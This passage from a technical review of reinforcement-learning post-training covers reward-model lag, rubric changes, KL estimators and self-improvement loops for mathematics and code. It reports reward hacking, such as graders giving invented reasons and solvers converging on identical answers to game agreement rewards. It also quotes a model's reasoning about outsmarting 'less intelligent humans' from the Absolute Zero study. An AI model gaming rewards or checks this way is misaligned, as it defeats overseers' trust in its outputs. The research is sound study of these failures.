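Most of that gain may have come from moving the reference. In single runs, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the reference moved scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% after the scorer was retrained once and 71.7% after it was retrained twice. To limit noise, the team raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the retrained scorer learned from nearly the original mixture of pairs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports better results from adapting the scorer continually during PPO. Whichever method developers use, they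 need to retest the scorer's accuracy on responses from the current policy.

### Slow judges add to the lag

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, describe scoring with a generative reward model as a full generation workload that competes with the policy for GPUs. Their system, PivotRL, moves GPUs between generation, scoring and training within seconds. On 128 GPUs, it achieved 1.81 to 2.05 times the throughput of systems where the three stages take turns, and 1.50 to 1.95 times that of systems where each stage has a fixed share of the GPUs.

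A judge that is only slightly too slow can create a large lag. Suppose the policy finishes ten rollouts a second, the judge scores nine, and each update uses 512. After an hour, 3,600 rollouts are waiting, and a new one waits 400 seconds, or about seven updates, to be scored. The queue grows by another 3,600 every hour unless the system limits generation or gives the judge more GPUs.

GRPO makes delays worse because it needs every score in a group before it can compute an advantage. If 5% of judgements are slow and the delays are independent, 34% of groups of eight are delayed by at least one. Checkers can cause the same problem when they run long test suites or check formal proofs, so developers need to measure the delay for each scorer.

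### Different ages in one batch

In a mixed run, a chat reply may take a minute while a software repair takes an hour. If the trainer updates the weights every five minutes, the repair finishes 12 versions after it started, and the chat reply finishes at most one version after it started. The verifiable rewards therefore come with older data than the preference rewards, unless a slow judge delays the chat replies.

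Published reports rarely give the lag for each signal, so the consequences have to be inferred. An age limit would mostly remove agent tasks. If each signal supplies half the rollouts and the limit discards 30% of the agent ones, the preference share rises from 50% to 59%. A correction that targets the most-changed tokens in the batch would also mainly affect agent tasks. Every update on chat data changes the policy and makes the unfinished agent rollouts more off-policy.

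Developers can log lag and discarded tokens separately for each signal, then restore the intended balance when they build the batch. Training separate teachers, as Reflection AI did for Beam, largely avoids the problem because each run can have its own lag limit.

### Changing a rubric during a run

When a developer changes a rubric, the queue still contains scores from the old version. Suppose a group has eight equally good responses. The old rubric gave four of them 0.8, and the new one gives the other four 0.5. GRPO assigns advantages of +1 to the first four and −1 to the rest, although the only difference is the rubric.

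If the whole group was scored with one version of the rubric, a constant difference between the old and new rubrics cancels out. But the ranking still follows the old criteria, so the update may reward the habit that the developer wanted to remove. This continues until the trainer has used up the old scores.

Importance ratios can't correct this either, but the remedy is simple because the text hasn't changed. The system can record the scorer version with each score, then rescore or discard the old rollouts. At a minimum, it should never mix scorer versions within a group. A policy that acts as its own judge has the same problem at every update, because each new set of weights is also a new scorer.

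When the scorer changes during PPO training, the value model still predicts the old scores, so Ackermann and colleagues reset both the value model and the optimiser's stored averages after each change. They got better results from a few widely spaced changes than from frequent ones, probably because a new value model is inaccurate at first. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that scorer errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives, which is a reason to fix a faulty rubric early.

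### The reference penalty in a mixed run

Preference training usually keeps the KL penalty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it the standard structural limit on reward hacking. Training with checkers often drops it, as *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) does in runs with 1,024 updates between synchronisations. The policy that best balances reward $r$ against the penalty explains both choices:

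$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, training with penalty strength $\beta$ can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the trained policy can reach a success rate of at most 96% with $\beta=0.1$, but only 2.7% with $\beta=0.3$. A strong penalty can therefore prevent the policy from learning hard problems.

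If a preference scorer overrates a stock phrase by one point, training can multiply the phrase's odds by up to the same $e^{1/\beta}$. The penalty limits real improvements and scoring errors alike, so it is most useful where errors are likely.

A mixed run can therefore use a larger $\beta$ on preference prompts than on checkable ones. The two kinds of prompt may also need different reference models. Lanchantin and colleagues found that, on mathematics, a fixed reference made responses more likely to collapse in length, so they updated it along with the generation software. On preference prompts, updating the reference lets the policy move further from the text the scorer was trained on, so it is safer to update it only after the scorer has passed a test on current responses. Using separate references requires memory for a second reference model, and the approach remains untested.

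### How a KL estimate can push the wrong way

Dropping the penalty entirely on checkable prompts may be unwise in asynchronous runs. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles at lags of 5, 10 and 20. A penalty of only 0.005 stabilised otherwise unstable runs, provided they estimated it suitably.

They compared two estimates of the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, K1 is $-\log u$ and K3, which GRPO uses, is $u-1-\log u$. Both are right on average when the data is on-policy, but their gradients depend on whether the trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss.

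The table shows the difference for a one-token response. A positive number raises the token's probability and a negative number lowers it. The numbers are given before multiplying by $\beta$ and subtracting any baseline. A correct penalty should raise the probability of the first token and lower that of the second.

| Estimate and position | Policy 0.1, reference 0.4 | Policy 0.4, reference 0.1 | Training runs |
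|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +1.39 | −1.39 | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | +3.00 | −0.75 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | −1.00 | −1.00 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −1.61 | −0.64 | Collapsed or unstable |

K3 in the reward pushes hardest against tokens that the policy already uses too little. K1 in the loss pushes down every sampled token equally. With on-policy data, the K1 pushes cancel on average, so they add noise but no penalty. With stale data, they don't cancel. If the old policy chose a token 60% of the time and the current one chooses it 50% of the time, the net push lowers that probability further. The policy then moves away from the stale data, regardless of the reference model.

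Of the four, only K1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient on-policy. With 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it scored higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics and science tests, and it also did better in the asynchronous evaluation. All four are biased off-policy. An exact correction needs the importance ratio of the whole rollout, which is too noisy for long text.

Including the K1 estimate of the KL penalty in the reward needs care with GRPO. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. Shah and colleagues used methods without that division, but a developer who keeps it can apply the penalty after normalising the rewards. Shah and colleagues used checkers in all their experiments, so it is still an open question which KL estimate works best with a learned scorer.

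### An experiment that would separate the effects

To isolate the reward, an experiment has to use the same prompts for both signals. Mathematics problems with known answers are suitable, because a preference scorer can rate the same responses that a checker marks. The main comparison could use one small model and one loss, with a small KL penalty throughout:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Reward | Checker; preference scorer; preference scorer reduced to pass or fail; preference score gated by the checker |
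| Updates between synchronisations | 1, 8, 32, 128 |
| Learning rate | Two constant rates, one four times the other |

This gives 32 settings, or 96 runs with three seeds each. The pass-or-fail scorer shows whether any difference comes from learned errors or just from the score being continuous. With two learning rates, runs can have different lags but the same product of interval and learning rate, which Song and colleagues found to predict collapse. A few more runs at intervals of 1 and 32 would remove the penalty or retrain the scorer halfway through.

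The team would regularly measure held-out accuracy, distance from the starting model, and how often the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one in current rollouts. People would rate the explanations to cover quality that the checker misses. The team should also log the effective sample size, since Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a drop in it reliably predicts noisier gradients.

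A run on stale data may look safer only because it has moved less from the starting model, so the key comparison is between runs that have moved the same distance. If the scorer is equally accurate at that distance however old the data is, developers can treat stale data and scorer errors as separate problems. If the scorer becomes less accurate as the data ages, preference prompts need a stricter age limit than prompts with checkable answers.

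A second stage could then train on both signals, with older checkable data in one run and older preference data in another. Changing the rubric halfway through training and comparing runs with and without a rescored queue would show how much damage the old scores do.

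## Building a self-improvement loop in mathematics and code

A checker gives no gradient on problems that the policy always or never solves, so a long run can run out of useful problems. One remedy is to let the model produce more of its own training material. In ordinary training with a checker, the model supplies only the answers, while people supply the problems and the scoring method. In a self-improvement loop, the model may also write the problems, compute the rewards, or both. Each round of training then changes the model that produces the next round's material.

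Such a loop still needs a signal that separates better answers from worse ones. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked these signals by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. They observe that the strength of the improvement shown so far follows the same ranking.

### Early loops: keeping the answers that work

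STaR, published in 2022, is one of the earliest self-improvement loops for language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each question in a set with known answers. The trainer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the process. If the model fails a question, the trainer gives it the answer and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. ReST-EM, from 2023, drops these hints and samples many solutions per problem. Both methods amount to reinforcement learning with a weight of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so unlike GRPO, they never push the model away from a mistake.

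People supplied the problems and answers for both STaR and ReST-EM. STaR trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to perform about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger on a test of common-sense questions. ReST-EM improved Google's PaLM 2 models more than fine-tuning on human-written solutions did, in both mathematics and code.

### AlphaProof: a proof checker behind every reward

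Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also learns from its own successes, but an exact checker determines which attempts succeed. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system uses Lean, a formal language whose software verifies every step of a proof. At each step, the model receives the current assumptions and what remains to be proved, then proposes a *tactic*, a short command that moves the proof forward. A tree search tries many sequences of tactics and concentrates on the promising ones.

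Every tactic receives a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, the part with the longest proof determines the score. A split into parts that need three and seven more steps scores −7, while a split into two parts that need five steps each scores −5, so the model learns to divide problems evenly.

AlphaProof's base model is a 3-billion-parameter network pretrained on code and mathematics. Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. They needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so they trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate ordinary mathematics problems. Experts translated about 2,500 problems for its initial training. To improve the translator, they sampled new translations and kept those that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's version,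 as in STaR but with a proof as the filter. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time. These errors do little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean verifies the result either way. A wrong translation changes which problem the model practises on, but it doesn't reward a wrong answer as an error in an answer key would.

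A scheduler gives priority to new problems and to those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it allows more search after each failure. The network then trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, learning to imitate their tactics and predict how many steps remain. Stale data is less of a problem than in GRPO because a verified proof stays correct however old the policy that found it, and imitation doesn't use an importance ratio. The main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took another 100,000.

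### Training on variants of a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it is given the problem. Gemini writes simpler, more general or related versions of the problem, then writes more based on the most promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them and on the original problem, with Lean checking every proof, until it solves the original or runs out of compute.

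The table gives the share of problems solved on two test sets, one of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and one of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Compute per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
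| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much compute as the second, so some of the gain might have come from searching longer. If every tenfold increase in search kept adding the same number of points, search alone would reach about 56% and 53% with 500 TPU-days. The trend might well flatten before then, but the table doesn't compare the two methods with equal compute.

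At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini proposed candidate answers for problems that asked for one. With a fourth solution from a separate geometry system, the total was 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

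The external inputs were therefore the million source problems, Mathlib, the experts' translations and Lean. Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof with its earlier checkpoints and with other provers, the best of which, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. They don't compare it with a version trained only on the few thousand problems that people had written in Lean, so the gain from the machine-translated problems is unknown.

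### DeepSeekMath-V2: a prover and a grader that improve each other

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Checking the final answer isn't enough either, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many problems ask only for a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model trained as a grader to provide the reward.

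DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an existing model, and had mathematicians grade a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The grader writes an analysis and then a grade $s'$, and its reward depends on the distance from the expert's grade $s$:

$$R_{\text{grader}}=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

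$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is another learned score, for whether the faults described in the analysis are real and justify the grade. Without it, the grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. Adding it raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the model that supplies $R_{\text{meta}}$, and the grades were as accurate as before.

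The prover is another copy of the model, trained with GRPO. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and the grader scores both:

$$R_{\text{prover}}=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\Big(0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the grader's grade for the proof and $s'$ is the prover's own. Suppose the grader gives the proof 0 and finds the reasoning in the prover's assessment sound. The prover receives a reward of 0.24 if it also graded the proof 0, and no reward if it graded the proof 1. If both grade the proof 1, the prover receives the full reward of 1. The prover can therefore increase its reward by finding its own mistakes and, if possible, fixing them before it finishes.

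As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader needs new training examples. DeepSeek generates many analyses of each new proof and has the model check any reported faults. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade pass this check, the proof receives that grade. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human grading.

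This reward mixes signals by multiplying the result of a program's check by a learned score. But the program checks only the layout, so the gate doesn't protect correctness as it did in the bug-fixing experiments described earlier. A prover can still earn a high reward for a false proof if the grader scores it highly. Retraining the grader on recent proofs keeps it current as the prover changes. But once the model also writes the labels, a proof with a mistake that its analyses consistently miss can be labeled correct in the next grader's training data.

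DeepSeekMath-V2 started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, and the external inputs were the competition problems and the experts' grades. With heavy search at test time, it solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, and how much it contributed to the results is unknown. Shao and colleagues don't report training the same model on the same problems with a fixed grader, a comparison that would have isolated the benefit of the loop.

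### NVIDIA's open recipe

Part of this comparison is possible because Moshkov and colleagues published results with and without reinforcement learning for their olympiad mathematics recipe. The base model was Nemotron 3 Ultra. The team selected 9,597 human-made proof problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which excluded those most likely to give groups with identical rewards. The reward largely follows DeepSeek's but gives a weight of 1 to the proof and 0 to the honesty of the prover's assessment of it.

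Training was asynchronous and used truncated importance sampling. Each update used 16 proofs for each of 128 problems. Of the 1,088 GPUs in a run, 512 trained the model, 512 generated proofs and 64 ran the grader. To limit the policy's randomness, the trainer ignored improbable tokens in successful proofs whenever entropy rose above 0.4.

The team made a second specialist by fine-tuning the base model on about 415,000 examples, including proofs, corrections and gradings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated the initial proof attempts. The table gives results on 30 problems worth 7 points each. Every model wrote, checked and refined its own proofs, and a jury of three outside models graded them.

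| Model | First-round proofs that passed its own check | Final proofs for all 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 70 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 188 |

Reinforcement learning added 18 points out of a possible 210, and fine-tuning added 3. Fine-tuning was better in the first round, while the reinforcement-learning model gained more from later rounds of checking and refinement. The three models together used more compute than the best single model, so their 8-point lead over it doesn't come only from combining them.

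At the 2026 IMO, the combined system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its graders and the outside jury had both estimated about 32. The difference came from two problems where both sets of models gave substantial credit to proofs that the official graders gave only one point each.

Moshkov and colleagues measured the graders' errors on 300 difficult proofs, using the jury's verdicts as the reference. The base model accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 22.8% of the correct ones. The competition system accepted a proof only if its two specialists gave it full marks in all 16 judgements. With this rule, it accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The rule suits a search, where wrongly accepting a proof ends work on the problem but wrongly rejecting one only delays the result. As a training reward, it would deny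 credit to about four in five correct proofs.

### Absolute Zero: one model that sets and solves the problems

AlphaProof and the two natural-language provers all start from human-made problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does without them by having one model both invent and solve coding problems. Running the code supplies the correct answer, so the model can't set a problem with a wrong answer key.

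Each problem is built from a program, an input and the output the program gives for it. The model has to work out one of the three:

- *The output*, given the program and input. This requires following the code step by step.
- *An input* that would produce the given output. Any input that works is correct.
- The program, given a description and some example inputs and outputs. The solution must also work on examples that the model hasn't seen.

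To propose a problem, the model sees a few of its earlier ones and writes something different. Python runs the new program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives two different results. The model then attempts the problem several times. If it succeeds in a fraction $s$ of the attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

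A problem earns the proposer 0 if the model never solves it, 0.75 if the model solves it a quarter of the time, and 0 if the model always solves it. A nearly impossible problem earns a high reward if the model solves it once, but it usually earns 0 because the model makes only a few attempts. With eight attempts and a true solve rate of $p$, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which is 0.07 at a solve rate of 1% and peaks at 0.65 at a solve rate of about 26%.

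The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and either role receives −1 for a badly formatted response. Both roles train the same weights. Because proposing and solving typically yield different rewards, the trainer calculates a separate baseline for each combination of role and problem type.

The external inputs were the Python interpreter, the prompts and formats that define the three tasks, and one trivial starting program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues report that the resulting model beat the best comparable model trained on human-made problems by 1.8 points, averaged over coding and mathematics. The two had different starting models, so the next table compares models with the same starting point.

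| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best rival trained on human-made problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Training on human-made problems gave better results for two of the three models. The competing methods also used different algorithms and data, so none of these differences isolates the effect of where the problems came from. Still, the coding exercises raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average from 27.5 to 38.4 without any mathematics problems in training, which is strong evidence that some coding skill transfers to mathematics. Larger models also gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

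Training the proposer made only a small difference. When the team trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Hiding the earlier problems from the proposer lowered it to 43.8, so variety may matter more than precisely targeted difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also found that the Llama model's reasoning included a worrying passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and they call for continued oversight of such loops.

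### Inserting and repairing bugs in real projects

Short Python functions teach little about working in a large codebase. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to real software projects, with one model in two roles. In the first, the model explores a project, works out how to run the tests, and introduces a bug by deleting code or undoing an earlier change. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. In the second, it sees the buggy project and the removed tests, and has to make all the tests pass.

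Programs check every bug before the repairer sees it. Tests that passed on the original code must fail with the bug, and at least some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. If the bug involves several files, restoring any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, which rules out irrelevant changes. The system also deletes the project's version history so the repairer can't find the original code there, and it restores the test files before grading.

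The bug-inserting role is rewarded according to the repair rate $s$:

$$r_{\text{inject}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug is invalid}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model receives a reward of 0.55 for a valid bug that it repairs a quarter of the time, and −0.8 for one that it always or never repairs. In the repairing role, it receives +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can also become a new problem, in which the model must fix both the original bug and its own faulty patch.

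The base model was CWM-sft, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The system received no bug descriptions or instructions for running tests, but the projects contained human-written code and tests. Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It also scored higher throughout training than a baseline that used ordinary reinforcement learning. The baseline had the same projects and settings, but also human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests, so it is a much closer comparison than the one in *Absolute Zero*.

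The difficulty reward again made little difference, since rewarding every valid bug equally, whatever its repair rate, worked almost as well. The instructions for creating bugs mattered more. When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, and the repairer learned less. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play was also worse than generating new ones, which supports keeping the loop running.

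### Repository self-play in 2026

Two later systems try to choose more useful bugs. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, use records of the model's earlier attempts. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, summarises recurring mistakes and successful strategies, and the training model uses these summaries to write new repair tasks. The reward for a valid task is

$$r_{\text{task}}=\cos(g_{\text{task}},\,g_{\text{trusted}})$$

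Here $g_{\text{task}}$ is the gradient from training on the new task and $g_{\text{trusted}}$ is the average gradient on a small set of trusted tasks. The cosine is 1 if both would change the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. A task therefore scores higher when practising it should also help with the trusted ones, regardless of its difficulty.

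The repairer's reward combines credit for fixing everything, for the share of failing tests fixed and for the share of passing tests left intact. Xiao and colleagues normalise the three separately with GDPO. Separate normalisation could reward caution too much. If no attempt fixes anything but some break a working test, an attempt that changed nothing receives a positive advantage.

Three rounds, each with 12,000 tasks, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6% to 50.4%. An adapted version of Wei and colleagues' method reached 47.0% with the same compute. The baselines are all self-improvement methods, so the main results don't show a gain over training on human-made problems. The external inputs were the projects, the larger model and the trusted tasks.

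In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first measured how many generated bugs were useful for training. In a sample of 63 bugs with four repair attempts each, the student model failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on three. Only the other 13 bugs (21%), which had mixed results, would have given GRPO a gradient. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 17 of the 47 bugs that the student never fixed.

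Their system therefore uses each bug for either imitation or reinforcement learning. If the student never repairs the bug and the teacher repairs it at least half the time, the student imitates the teacher's successful repairs. The student then tries again, and any bug it now repairs some of the time, but less often than the teacher, is used for reinforcement learning. The bug-inserting model earns a reward when its bug qualifies for either use.

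The table shows scores for the student, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, after different kinds of training. This training did not cover Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play alone | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with teacher's repairs | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Imitating the teacher on prepared tasks | 30.8% | 9.8% |
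| SWE-MeM (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on prepared tasks) | 31.1% | not reported |

Self-play alone, Liang and colleagues' version of Wei and colleagues' method, gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7.8 in the original, and finished behind both methods that used prepared tasks. The original gain may have been larger because CWM-sft had not yet been through reinforcement learning and so had more left to learn. The newer experiment also started from only 101 real issues, which may have limited its gain. Self-play's advantage over human-made problems in the original experiment may not carry over to other models.

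SWE-growth leads SWE-MeM by 0.6 points, which is less than the roughly one-point variation between repeated evaluations of the same model. Its results on SWE-bench Pro are therefore about as good as those of ordinary training. It used far fewer starting issues, but it also had a strong teacher and an initial round of imitating another model, Kimi K3. Terminal-Bench provides better evidence for the loop, because SWE-growth gained 6.2 points there, while imitating the teacher on prepared tasks lowered the score by 1.2.

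### Rewards from agreement

Some loops train without known correct answers. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), from 2025, samples many answers to an unlabelled question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. AlphaProof's training on variants is also called test-time reinforcement learning, but it uses a checker, which TTRL does not.

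Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem: 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. With majority voting as the reward, each 12 receives an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. If 12 is right, the update is the same as a checker would have produced. If 15 is right, the update makes the model less likely to give the correct answer. Majority voting therefore helps when the model's mistakes are scattered, since the right answer can then win with well under half the votes, but does harm when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

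People still supplied TTRL's questions. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the unlabelled 2024 AIME questions more than doubled its score on them. Across the experiments, TTRL performed nearly as well as training on the same questions with the correct answers. This shows that a model can use the accuracy of its majority vote to improve its single answers, but gains on the training questions are weaker evidence of general improvement than gains on new ones.

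R-Zero goes further and has the model write the questions too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe its reward for a question as

$$r_{\text{question}}=\max\Big(0,\ 1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|-\lambda\,\frac{|C|}{B}\Big)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the majority, $|C|$ is the number of similar questions in the batch, $B$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition. Before that penalty, a question earns 1 if half the answers agree, 0.5 if a quarter agree and 0 if they all do. But agreement only stands in for success. An ambiguous question that splits the model's answers evenly earns as much as a sound one that it solves half the time. When Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the MATH data set, accuracy peaked in round four.

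*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is rewarded for agreement instead of correctness. In a loop like *Absolute Zero*, one model wrote Python programs as the proposer and predicted their output as the solver. Each prediction earned either a reward for being correct or a reward equal to the share of attempts that agreed with it. Accuracy rose from about 14% to 71% when both roles used the true output, and to 67% when the solver's reward came from agreement, even if the proposer also relied on its own claimed answers.

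The agreement reward thus kept 93% of the gain. Python was still essential because it admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When Pu and colleagues removed that filter, accuracy on the Python task fell below 1% with either kind of reward.

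## How self-improvement loops stall or collapse

An outside check in a self-improvement loop can decide which problems the model trains on and which answers earn a reward. Pu and colleagues varied these two roles separately in the Python loop described earlier, using a 4-billion-parameter model. They call the filter that rejects faulty or inconsistent programs the *gate*. They repeated the runs in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program returns exactly one whole number.

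| Proposer's answers | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claims | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claims | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
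| Its own claims | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Without the gate, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on chance details such as random hash values. Solvers learn nothing about such programs, even from a reward based on the true output. The tiny language doesn't allow programs of this kind, and solvers trained in it with rewards for true outputs stayed near their starting level.

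Solvers rewarded for agreement failed in both languages. The easiest way for a solver to make its 16 attempts agree is to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. In Python, agreement was almost total within about 200 steps, while accuracy was close to zero. The tiny-language test had 150 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to show the falls to 38% and 18%, but not to confirm the gains with the gate on.

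### A leaking gate

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a random share of the programs that failed its check. Both roles relied on the model's own answers. When the gate admitted 5% of failed programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems widened from 0.16 to 0.44, but held-out accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% when the gate admitted 20%, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%.

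The average score across several kinds of test did not reflect that last drop. With the 40% leak, the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, even though the model had completely lost the skill it was practising.

This gate accepts every valid program, so even when it also accepts 40% of invalid ones, its recall minus its false-positive rate is 0.6. Earlier theory on noisy checkers predicts learning whenever that difference is positive, but it assumes a fixed set of problems. In a self-improvement loop, the invalid programs that get through also change what the proposer writes next. The comparison isn't exact, because the theory concerns errors in a correctness reward and these solvers were rewarded for agreement.

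In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict. The same leak had done little harm when it was present from the start, but with only one run, it is unclear whether the timing mattered or the difference was chance.

With the gate off and the solver rewarded only for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts reach agreement faster. Both runs ended below 1%, so the effect was only on the speed of collapse. In the tiny language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, so the paradox may not be general.

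A strict gate prevented collapse, but learning still stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs qualified for the training pool, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver. With true outputs for both roles, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly, mostly from saved problems, until it stopped improving at step 440.

### Training past the peak

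A model that learns from its own attempts can also collapse when it trains on problems written by people. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, without GRPO's normalisation. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Training restarted from step 50 ended at 81% after 20 more steps, while training restarted from step 150 ended at 0%.

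The main experiment chained ten campaigns of 20 steps, each starting from the previous one's weights. Lin's early-stopping rule carried forward each campaign's best checkpoint instead of its last. It also capped the next campaign at three steps more than the previous one had taken to peak.

| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Runs | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% |
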